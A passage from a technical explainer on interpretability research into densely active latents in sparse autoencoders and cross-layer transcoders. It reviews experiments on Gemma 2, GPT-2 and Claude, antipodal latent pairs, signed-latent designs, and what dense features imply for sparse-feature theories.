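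To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on other text. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A plain average over latents can be misleading. An autoencoder could score well if nearly all its latents each responded to one particular pair of words, while a small group of unintelligible dense latents did all the reconstruction. The researchers also weighted each latent's score by how often the latent was active.

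The plain averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all the autoencoders, but for those trained with the new penalty the scores rose again at high L0, and the researchers couldn't explain why. At low L0, Gated autoencoders scored best. The evidence that the penalty improves interpretability is mixed, and the researchers had not tested whether it helps with practical tasks such as steering a model.

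A reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a space in which the model represents something on every token, and that one axis could look meaningless by itself. A penalty that split such an axis into rarer latents might raise the interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, since the added penalty lacks the rationale of the usual sparsity penalty, which relates to how briefly one can describe the activations.

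The table gives this objection some support. Replacing one latent with fifty rarer ones does not reduce the L0 penalty but cuts the new penalty by more than 80%. If a model had a direction for position, the new penalty would favour replacing a latent for "late in the text" with many latents for short stretches of it. Each of those might be easier to explain, even though the model had only one variable. The researchers had raised this possibility themselves, and one of them replied that it was quite plausible. They defended the penalty as a proof of concept, arguing that a training method needs no theoretical justification if the resulting autoencoder does well on the right measures. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores were the right measure.

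Google DeepMind has since used a version of the penalty on a large scale in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. With a strong frequency penalty, no latents active on more than 10% of tokens remained. Among those left, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the collection use such a penalty. Other developers have kept the plain L0 penalty, as in the autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A researcher who compared the two collections would find dense latents missing from Gemma 3's autoencoders, but could not infer from this whether Gemma 3 has dense features.

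The Gemma 3 autoencoders also use Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a good reconstruction without the rest. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* recommends this method for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. In standard autoencoders, latents for more specific concepts take over some of the tokens on which a general latent should be active. Real dense features can therefore be missing even from autoencoders without a frequency penalty. Matryoshka training should help recover them. However, a latent for all nouns, for example, would probably be active on more than 10% of tokens, so the frequency penalty would discourage it.

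### Removing the directions and training again

If the training procedure creates dense latents regardless of the data, an autoencoder should develop them even when the directions that usually give rise to them are missing. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text, identified its dense latents, and removed the component of every activation that lay in the space those latents span. They then trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

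For comparison, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the whole experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the autoencoder trained without the dense directions learned hardly any dense latents, while the one trained without the other directions still learned many. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also reports that no new dense latents appear after this kind of removal. Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the residual stream, and the TopK loss permits them but doesn't produce them from arbitrary activations.

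Sun and colleagues matched the number of latents they removed, but a latent active on 40% of tokens usually accounts for more of the variance than one active on 0.5%. Removing the dense directions therefore probably took away more of the signal. The comparison would be stronger with a control that removed directions without dense latents but with the same variance, which would show whether density or variance matters. The test also covers only the last layer, and Sun and colleagues found that the number of dense latents increases in the last two layers.

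More training of the same kind is unlikely to remove dense latents. Sun and colleagues counted them throughout the training of the autoencoders in this experiment, and the numbers stopped changing within about the first 100,000 steps. This result alone would also fit an artefact that consistently lowers the loss.

The workshop paper also compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The dense latents spanned much the same space each time, although the individual latents differed. This is good evidence that the space comes from the language model rather than the random starting point. It is also a reason not to interpret any single dense latent as a feature, because another training run would have divided the same space differently.

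### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. If e_i is latent i's row in the encoder matrix and d_i its column in the decoder matrix, the score is

s_i = max_{j≠i} [ cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity. If another latent has almost opposite weights in both matrices, both similarities are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two similarities of −0.95, for example, give a score of 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, so Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found that the highest scores came only from opposite weights.

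Latents that are active more often tend to have higher scores, and most of those active on over 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The trend appears in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU autoencoders for two layers of Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't depend on one autoencoder design or one language model.

The likely reason is that latents can't be negative. Suppose the model represents a variable z along a direction d, and z takes both positive and negative values. A latent with decoder column d can add a positive multiple of d to the reconstruction, but it can't subtract one, so it covers only half of the line. A second latent with decoder column −d covers the other half. With ReLU activations, the two together give

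ReLU(z) d + ReLU(−z)(−d) = z d

The workshop paper reports that opposite latents are never active at the same time, but this mostly follows from their weights, so it is not separate evidence that they form a meaningful pair.

An autoencoder could also cover the line with a single latent. If z never falls below −3, the decoder bias can include −3d and the latent can have activation z + 3. But that latent is active on every token, while a pair can stay inactive when z is close to zero. If d is perpendicular to everything else, reconstructing z reduces the squared error by z², so with an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, activating a latent lowers the loss only when z² is greater than λ. If z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is 0.25, each member of the pair is active on about 31% of tokens and neither is active on the remaining 38%. The pair therefore adds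 an average of 0.62 to L0, compared with 1 for the single latent.

The same calculation can explain why sparser autoencoders have fewer dense latents. If λ rises to 1.69, each member of the pair is active only when z is more than 1.3 from zero on its side, which happens on about 9.7% of tokens. Neither latent then counts as dense, although the variable in the language model hasn't changed.

Sun and colleagues found, as did the workshop paper, that some dense latents are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector. This would make sense if z has a nonzero average. The bias could supply that average, and the pair could represent the variation above and below it.

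### Latents with a sign

If non-negativity is what creates the pairs, an autoencoder with signed latents shouldn't need them. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, propose such a design. Instead of the k largest values, AbsTopK keeps the k values that are furthest from zero, together with their signs:

AbsTopK(u)_i = u_i if |u_i| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

Zhu and colleagues derive this from the problem that autoencoders approximate, which is to find a code z that minimises

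½ |x − Dz − b|² + λ R(z)

Here the columns of D are the dictionary directions, b is a bias and R penalises codes that aren't sparse. A standard method for such problems improves the code in repeated steps, and the first step, starting from zero, has the form of an autoencoder's encoder. If R counts the non-zero entries and forbids negative ones, this step gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Fixing the number of non-zero entries at k instead gives TopK, and also allowing negative entries gives AbsTopK. Sparsity doesn't require latents to be non-negative, so that restriction is a separate design choice.

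In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the same latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. Across four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU. On seven probing and steering tasks, it matched or beat a method that finds a concept's direction from labelled examples by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. A later design, proposed in a June 2026 abstract in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, also uses signed latents, in a Gated autoencoder, so that "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" would no longer need separate latents.

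Signed latents would change the number of dense latents without making the underlying variable any sparser. In the example with λ = 0.25, one signed latent active on 62% of tokens would replace two that are each active on 31%. A pair active on 6% of tokens each would become one latent active on 12%, which is above the 10% threshold. Part of the count of dense latents is therefore an artefact of non-negativity, which makes a single variable appear twice in the dictionary.

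But opposite directions don't always belong to one variable. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, they often belonged to separate features that never occurred together. A signed latent would combine two such features even if they were unrelated. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to look at how the rest of the language model uses the direction. The two ends of a single variable should have opposite effects on the output, while two unrelated features could have unrelated effects.

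### A real space with the wrong axes

The retraining test concerns a space as a whole, and many sets of latents can span the same space. Sparsity normally helps determine which set an autoencoder learns. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, are each active on 1% of tokens, and never occur together. Latents that match the two directions add 0.02 to L0. If both latents are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, reconstructing either feature requires both latents, so they add 0.04. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the correct directions.

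This advantage disappears with two dense variables. If both have a substantial value on nearly every token, the autoencoder needs about two active latents per token whichever perpendicular axes it uses. It can rotate the axes without changing the reconstruction or the sparsity. This explains how different training runs could find the same space but different latents.

Sun and colleagues accept that their dense latents may be mixtures of the model's real dense features. For example, if position and confidence were independent and varied equally, an autoencoder could use their sum for one axis and their difference for the other. Ignoring sign, each axis would have a correlation of 0.71 with both position and confidence. A researcher who examined the latents one at a time might call both position latents, or find neither interpretable. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With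 Your SAE?* argues more generally that an autoencoder succeeds only when the concepts in the data are organised as its design assumes. The usual designs assume sparsity, so they cannot reliably choose the right axes for features that are always active.

The space might also contain no dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features. Suppose 200 features, each active on 0.5% of tokens independently of the others, all have a small component along the same direction. At least one of them is active on 63% of tokens, so the direction is used on most tokens. An autoencoder with too few latents to represent all 200 could reduce its error by using one dense latent for the shared component. Removing that direction and retraining the autoencoder would make the dense latent disappear, just as it would if the model had a single variable there.

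A larger dictionary could help distinguish the two explanations. If the autoencoder had a separate latent for each of the 200 features, it would no longer need the dense one. A variable with a value on every token, however, would still require frequently active latents unless the autoencoder split it into ranges. Sun and colleagues found dense latents at both dictionary sizes, but doubling the dictionary is a weak test because a language model may have far more features than either size allows. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still found dense latents in a dictionary of 131,000 latents, though in a different model. Tracking the same directions in one model across a series of much larger dictionaries would show which dense latents split into sparse features and which remain.

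## What do the frequently active latents represent?

The retraining test shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in the residual stream, but not what varies along those directions. To find out, Sun and colleagues examined the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each layer. They sorted the dense latents into six classes, each with an automatic test:

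| Class | Test | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from a boundary in the text | Sentences and paragraphs mostly before layer 10, context throughout |
| Meaningful word | Part of speech predicts when the latent is active (AUC above 0.75) | Early layers |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of steering flips go the right way | Middle layers |
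| Null space | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the unembedding matrix's ten weakest directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most begin with the same character | Last layer |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Across the network |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs by judgement and don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passes two tests, they assign it to the class whose test they trust more.

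### Distance from a boundary

For the position class, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder column. They correlated the projections with each token's distance from the start of the context, the last newline and the last full stop. A projection has a value even where the latent is inactive, so this tests the direction regardless of the latent's threshold.

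A rank correlation of 0.4 is a fairly low threshold, since its square is only 0.16. But for each boundary, a group of latents is clearly separated from the rest, which is better evidence than passing the cutoff. It makes sense for a model to keep such information available on every token, since knowing how long a sentence already is, for example, helps it predict a full stop.

Rank correlation compares only the order of values. Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, and in such models an attention head can produce a position signal that changes quickly over the first tokens and then hardly at all. If there were little noise, that signal would still order the tokens correctly, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that Gemma 2 can distinguish the 700th position from the 800th.

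Sentences and paragraphs are also hard to separate, because newlines usually follow full stops. Latents that correlate with one distance tend to correlate with the other, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of them mix two related features. But a latent in layer 5 seems to track paragraphs, because its pattern stayed the same when the researchers added newlines that only changed the formatting.

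Another latent in layer 5 activates at the beginnings of sentences, and strongly on topic sentences. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* listed latents for topic sentences as a separate finding. It also listed latents for numeric data, which have no class of their own in the later taxonomy.

### Position latents at GPT-2's input

GPT-2 allows a cleaner test because the input to its first layer is just a token vector plus a position vector. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau added every token vector to every position vector and ran an autoencoder on the results. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of these averages as its position score. The 50 or so position latents are those with high scores.

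No latent in this autoencoder represented both position and tokens. Chughtai and Lau don't expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information. They also found that each of the first few positions has its own latent, and sometimes several.

These latents need not be dense. If 50 of them divided the 128 positions evenly, each would be active on only about 2% of tokens.

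The shape of the position signal may explain why Gemma's position latents look different. If position moves the residual stream along a nearly straight line, as it does in Llama 2, one direction captures most of the signal, and an autoencoder can cover that direction with a pair of dense latents. No single direction captures most of a curve like GPT-2's, so a chain of local latents can describe it better.

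The autoencoder's training texts ended at position 128, and beyond that its reconstructions were worse than a random vector of similar norm. The position latents responded as if the tokens came much earlier in the text. A latent for arrows such as "->" also activated on the word fragment "leep". Chughtai and Lau attribute the failure to position vectors that were absent from the autoencoder's training data, and note that autoencoders for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, don't seem to have the problem. A label for a position latent may therefore be accurate only at positions covered in training.

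### Confidence and first letters at the output

In the last layer, many dense latents respond to directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. Sun and colleagues measured what fraction of the length of each latent's encoder row lies in the ten weakest directions. The fraction is below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents at layer 25. Of the few latents above 0.2, 75% are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents in that layer.

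These latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. Most of the tokens they promote were rare in the training data. Entropy neurons write to the same kind of space, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the latents also affect the model's confidence.

They selected the latents with a fraction above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair. For each latent, they replaced the residual stream's component along its decoder direction with a constant from the autoencoder's bias, which removes any information the direction carried. They then compared the change in the model's output entropy with the change for 50 random latents.

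Ablating some null-space latents changed the entropy much more than ablating the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, so the component along that direction normally makes the model's predictions less confident. The effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner also correlates strongly with the output entropy.

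This is the best-supported interpretation in the taxonomy, because it rests on a correlation, an intervention and a test of the mechanism. The direction behaves like a running measure of uncertainty in the final stream, but the experiment doesn't identify the components that write to it.

Some null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these may carry the attention-sink signal instead. The cutoff of 0.2 is also loose, because a latent that just passes has only 4% of its encoder row's squared length in the ten directions.

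Alphabet latents directly raise or lower the logits of tokens that begin with the same character. Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder column by the unembedding matrix and listed the 100 tokens whose logits it raises most and the 100 whose logits it lowers most. For 114 latents at layer 25, at least 90 tokens in at least one of the two lists begin with the same character, ignoring spaces. Of these latents, 21 are dense, and they make up about a fifth of the dense latents in that layer.

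The dense latents cover broad sets of tokens. One latent, for the letter R, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with that letter. Latents for longer prefixes, such as "br" or "cur", are active on only about 0.6% of tokens.

The letter is the first letter of the token the model is about to predict, not the one it has just read. The latent for U is active on 11% of tokens, but only about 1% of words in English text begin with U, so the latents can't simply indicate the next letter. The U latent may be active whenever a word beginning with U is possible, or it may suppress such words where they are unlikely. The test uses only weights, so it can't distinguish these explanations or show how much the latents affect predictions on real text.

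### Parts of speech and the direction of greatest variance

In the early layers, the activations of many dense latents correlate with the type of word. Sun and colleagues recorded activations on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech label. Single categories such as verbs predicted the activations poorly, but a broad group of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted them with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents.

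AUC measures how well one variable predicts another, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. When both variables are yes-or-no, it reduces to

AUC = ½ [P(meaningful | active) + P(not meaningful | inactive)]

An AUC of about 0.8 can't distinguish a latent that represents all meaningful words from one that represents a small subset of them. The AUC is 0.8 if 80% of the tokens on which a latent is active are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens on which it is inactive are not. But if half of all tokens are meaningful words and a latent is active on 15% of tokens, all of them meaningful, the AUC is still 0.79, although the latent is inactive on 70% of the meaningful words.

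Some examples are narrower than the class name. One latent in layer 3 selects proper nouns. In layer 2, one latent in an antipodal pair is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". This split does not match the grouping.

The last class is defined by variance rather than meaning. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component of the residual stream. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found that this holds mainly for that one pair, because the other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of even the first five components.

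At layer 12, the pair appeared in autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, along with few other frequently active latents. A larger dictionary should split up a mere sum of sparse features, so the pair's persistence suggests that it represents a single variable. Yet the pair has no obvious meaning, and an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by reconstructing the direction of greatest variance, whatever the model uses that direction for.

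### Latents that stay active over long passages

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long unbroken stretches of text, and position doesn't explain these runs. If a latent's activity were independent from token to token, a latent active on 30% of tokens would stay active for only about 1.4 tokens at a time on average. Sun and colleagues used this kind of baseline to find latents with unusually long runs.

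Within one text, such a latent often seems to have a specific topic. In one text, for example, latent 7541 in layer 12 is active on facts about a casino, and its antipodal partner, latent 2009, is active on the search for a buyer. In another text, latent 7541 is active on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference. When Sun and colleagues prompted a language model to explain latent 7541 using passages from a single text, it produced specific explanations, such as a particular rock band or book series. When the passages came from different texts, it produced vague descriptions, such as lists of related items.

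They tested whether these directions affect what the model writes by steering with antipodal pairs. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a web text, ending after a newline, and collected the passages of five or more tokens on which each latent had been active. Gemma then wrote one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent in the pair. To steer, they removed the residual stream's component in the space spanned by the two latents and added a vector in the chosen direction, at twice the latent's strength in that text.

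Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's passages or the second's, or unclear. A flip is a change in this judgement between the unsteered and steered continuations. For a pair of latents in layer 13, 81.5% of flips went in the direction of steering, compared with 76.5% for a pair in layer 12. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 flips. If flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of 30 or more out of 40 going in the direction of steering would be about 0.1%.

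They then had the judge use passages from other texts where the same latents were active. For the eleven pairs they list, in layers 12 to 17, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

Sun and colleagues favour the interpretation that these directions work as registers. The model would use one end of a direction for whichever idea is active in the current text and the other end for a competing idea, so the latent would have no fixed meaning. They call such latents context-binding, but say their results don't prove a binding mechanism.

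Alternatively, each direction may have one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words. Suppose one end stood for giving background and the other for reporting events. In an article about a casino, steering towards the first end would produce background about the casino. The judge would see the connection to other passages in the same article, but not to background passages about healthcare. Both interpretations therefore predict the jump in unclear judgements, and the successful steering shows only that the directions affect the model's output.

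Long runs of activity don't establish what a latent represents either. *Priors in Time* (2025) models a language model's activations as the sum of a slowly changing part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new at each token. A standard autoencoder processes each token separately, so it has to reconstruct the slow part every time, and the latents that do this would stay active. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the latents of standard autoencoders in general persist in this way, with past activations continuing to contribute along the same directions.

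A sharper test would be to move a passage between texts. If a direction had a fixed abstract meaning, the same paragraph should activate the same end of it in every text. If the direction were a register, the paragraph could activate either end, depending on what else the text was about.

### How the dense latents change with depth

The classes of dense latents appear in a rough order through the network. Early layers have latents for word types and for position in a sentence or paragraph, middle layers have context-binding latents, and the last layers add latents for letters and confidence.

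The share of latents that are dense barely changes between layers 5 and 23, then rises in the last two layers. It spikes at some points in layers 0 to 4, mainly because of meaningful-word latents just above the 10% threshold. The spikes disappear at thresholds of 20% and 30%, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in autoencoder training.

Principal angles measure the overlap between the spaces that dense latents span in different layers. The method matches the directions of two spaces as closely as possible and measures the angles between the matched directions, so 0 degrees means overlap and 90 degrees means none. By this measure, for latents active on more than 20% of tokens, layers 0 to 4 share one space, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both.

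For comparison, the spaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents from each layer were almost perpendicular. This shows that the overlap isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that dense features persist across more layers than sparse ones. Each sample contains only 100 of more than 16,000 latents, so samples from different layers would rarely share a feature even if every feature persisted.

### Dense latents in a cross-layer transcoder

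Frequently active latents represent partly different things in another kind of dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) described the ten most frequently active latents in a dictionary of 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The dictionary came from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used it to trace how Claude produces particular answers.

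It is a cross-layer transcoder, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain in detail. An autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives. A transcoder reads the residual stream before an MLP and predicts what the MLP will add. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer:

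a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the latents that read it, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty

λ Σ_i tanh(c |w_i| a_i)

where w_i joins all of latent i's decoder vectors into one and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, more activation costs almost nothing extra. Like an L0 penalty, it therefore doesn't specifically discourage dense latents.

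In their note on dense latents, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Most concern tokenisation or grammar. One is active on content words, one on newlines and one on commas. Another marks places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and another marks possible ends of sentences or clauses. They presented the work as preliminary and based their interpretations on inspecting examples.

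They were surprised to find interpretable dense latents, because in such a large dictionary one might expect each to split into many rarer ones. Their finding is some evidence that dense latents don't arise only because the dictionary is too small, although it comes from a different model and method than the Gemma results.

The dense transcoder latents don't form antipodal pairs. Chen and Batson compared the joined decoder vectors and found cosine similarities of about 0.5 among the latents for content words, newlines and commas. The two latents closest to opposite in meaning, for unlikely and possible sentence endings, had a similarity of only −0.14.

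Anthropic attributes the difference to what the two methods reconstruct. An antipodal pair in an autoencoder covers the two halves of one line, whereas a transcoder latent describes an operation that adds a certain vector under a certain condition. Opposite conditions need not have opposite effects. For example, an MLP might promote full stops and capital letters when a sentence could be ending, and nouns when an ending is unlikely.

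The comparison also covers only decoder weights, whereas Sun and colleagues' antipodality score requires both encoder and decoder weights to be opposite. Two transcoder latents could still have opposite encoder weights but unrelated decoder weights.

Another difference between the methods is that autoencoders at later layers must reconstruct variables that attention has written into the residual stream, such as position in a rotary model, while a transcoder needs a latent for such a variable only if an MLP responds to it. This may be why most of the ten have no clear counterparts among the dense latents in the workshop paper. The exception is the latent for content words, which resembles two that the workshop paper associated with the meaning of phrases.

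A cross-layer transcoder may also misrepresent the steps a model computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The interpretations of the ten latents therefore describe the transcoder's approximation of Claude, and interventions on Claude itself would have to confirm them.

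### What the taxonomy leaves out

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents in Gemma. They explain a larger share in the last layer, where null-space and alphabet latents make up about 60% of the dense latents if the two classes don't overlap. Some of the latents they classify are still unexplained, because the principal-component pair has no known meaning and some null-space latents have no known effect.

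Some of the remaining dense latents may be unexplained because researchers examined them one at a time. In general, sparse autoencoder latents that reappear when training starts from another random seed tend to be more active than those that don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an average activation frequency of 0.44% for stable latents and 0.18% for unstable ones. Dense latents are an exception, because they are far more active than either group but only the space they span is stable across seeds.

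Researchers could therefore predict a variable such as sentence length or entropy from all the dense latents in a layer together, instead of correlating it with each latent separately. They could then remove the directions that these variables account for and see how much of the dense space remains.

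## What do dense features imply for the claim that models compute with sparse features?

The claim that language models compute with sparse features has a strong form, in which every feature is rarely active, and a weak form, in which most features are rarely active but a few may be active nearly all the time.

Position and confidence contradict the strong form of the claim, because both have a value on every token. Counting each short stretch of positions as a separate, rarely active feature could rescue the claim, but it would not explain why a single operation works on all of these features. For example, Claude's boundary heads rotate the whole curve for character count at once. If each range of counts were an unrelated feature, there would be no reason for the same rotation to work for every range.

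The weak form of the claim, that most features are sparse, still holds, although counting latents is poor evidence for it. More than 99% of the latents in Gemma's last-layer autoencoder are not dense, but that share depends on the training objective, which rewards sparsity, and on the dictionary size, which researchers choose. A better argument is that most of the information a model stores, such as facts about a minor politician, is irrelevant to most texts. Even if most features are sparse, most of the computation may not be, because one dense feature can be active for as many predictions as a hundred sparse ones combined.

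### A few exceptions with their own dimensions

Perhaps dense features are exceptions, which superposition theory allows. The interference estimate suggests that a variable with a value on every token is better given its own dimension, and Gemma 2 2B has enough dimensions for this. The figures from Sun and colleagues imply about 105 dense latents in its last layer, where the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Even with one dimension each, these latents would use less than 5% of the total, and the two latents in an antipodal pair need only one dimension between them.

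Small transformers do represent dense variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token was a code number for one combination of the processes' outputs, and nothing in the training data showed that the 432 code numbers stood for combinations.

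To predict well, a model must keep a running estimate of the state of every process. Each estimate has three components with a fixed total, so it varies in two dimensions. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

In a transformer with 120 dimensions, eleven accounted for 95% of the variance after training. Versions with 480 dimensions, enough for all the combinations, gave similar results, so a shortage of space cannot explain the compact solution. The processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, which needed 14 dimensions in total when measured one at a time and 12 when measured together. Shai and colleagues then added noise that made separate estimates less accurate than joint ones. The models still used about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later.

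These variables are dense by design, because every token carries information about all five processes. The experiment therefore shows how transformers store dense variables, but not how many of them ordinary language contains.

It also challenges the idea that dense features are ordinary features that are often active. In superposition theory, features overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate. In these transformers, states that lead to similar predictions had similar vectors even when there were plenty of dimensions, so the overlap carried information. Shai and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the assumption that all concepts would be perpendicular given enough dimensions, and suggest that such subspaces may explain some dense latents. Their conclusion is too strong if a "concept" means a whole process, since the processes became nearly perpendicular.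 It applies to the states within one process, which are better described as points in a small subspace than as separate directions.

### What the exceptions cost an autoencoder

A few dozen dense directions take up little of Gemma's capacity but a large share of its autoencoder's active latents. For example, 105 dense latents, each active on more than 10% of tokens, would account for more than 10.5 of the latents active on an average token.

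Sun and colleagues do not report the L0 of this autoencoder, so the share of active latents that are dense depends on an assumption. Some autoencoders of the same size for Gemma 2 have an L0 close to 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, report that values below 100 are very common among public autoencoders, even for large models. The table gives the share for three values of L0 and three average densities:

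| L0 | Dense latents active on 10% of tokens | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 100 | 11% | 21% | 32% |
| 200 | 5% | 11% | 16% |

The 10% column gives minimum values. The single-letter alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues list are active on 11% to 16% of tokens, and other dense latents are active on more than 30%. With an L0 of 100, about 0.6% of the dictionary therefore accounts for over a tenth of all activity, and perhaps much more.

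How dense latents affect the others depends on the type of autoencoder. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so each active dense latent takes a place that another could have used. Gemma's public autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets no such limit, so dense latents displace others only indirectly, when researchers raise the sparsity penalty to reach a target L0.

### A dense part and a sparse part

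One remedy is to exempt the dense directions from the sparsity constraint. The residual stream vector would then have the form

x = b + Bz + Df

where b is a constant, B has a few columns, z can take any value on every token, D is a large dictionary and f is sparse.

Delisle and Tan tested a version of this in which B has one column, the first principal component. They subtracted that component from the activations, trained a TopK autoencoder on the remainder, and added the component back to the reconstruction. Standard autoencoders had handled this component badly. On tokens with massive activations (extremely large values in a few coordinates), about 63 of their 64 active latents overlapped with it in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

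Delisle and Tan then compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another autoencoder. In the models where the standard method did badly, the shared portion of the 50 most important latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the first principal component also fell in every model, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. Most of this gain remained when they reduced the number of sparse latents to 63 to make up for the extra component.

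This is good evidence for treating a dominant direction separately, but a dominant direction need not be dense. Its variance can come from very large values on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token of each text reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so the component is a rare signal in that model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% after the same exclusion, so other tokens must also have large values along the first component.

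The benefit was also small in Gemma, the model whose dense latents researchers have studied most, with the shared portion rising only from 87% to 93.5% in Gemma 2 2B. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component accounts for 11% of the variance, separating it did not help. Gemma's dense latents are most numerous in its last two layers, so a separate first component may do little for most of them.

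Sun and colleagues came closer to the relevant test by removing all of Gemma's dense directions and training a new autoencoder. They reported how often the new latents were active, but not whether these latents were more accurate or reproducible.

A change of penalty can also make the important latents reproducible, without a separate dense part. Suppose the autoencoder has to reconstruct a vector of length a in direction v. One latent pointing along v can do this with activation a. So can two latents with directions

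cos θ v + sin θ u and cos θ v − sin θ u

where u is perpendicular to v. Their sideways parts cancel if each has activation a/(2 cos θ). TopK has no reason to favour the single latent as long as both fit within the limit. An L1 penalty does, because the activations add up to a in one case and a/cos θ in the other. If cos² θ is 0.1, the pair costs about three times as much.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. The shared portion of the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The training loss therefore partly caused the instability of these latents, so the instability does not prove that the model needs a separate dense part.

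### Mixtures that the autoencoder failed to separate

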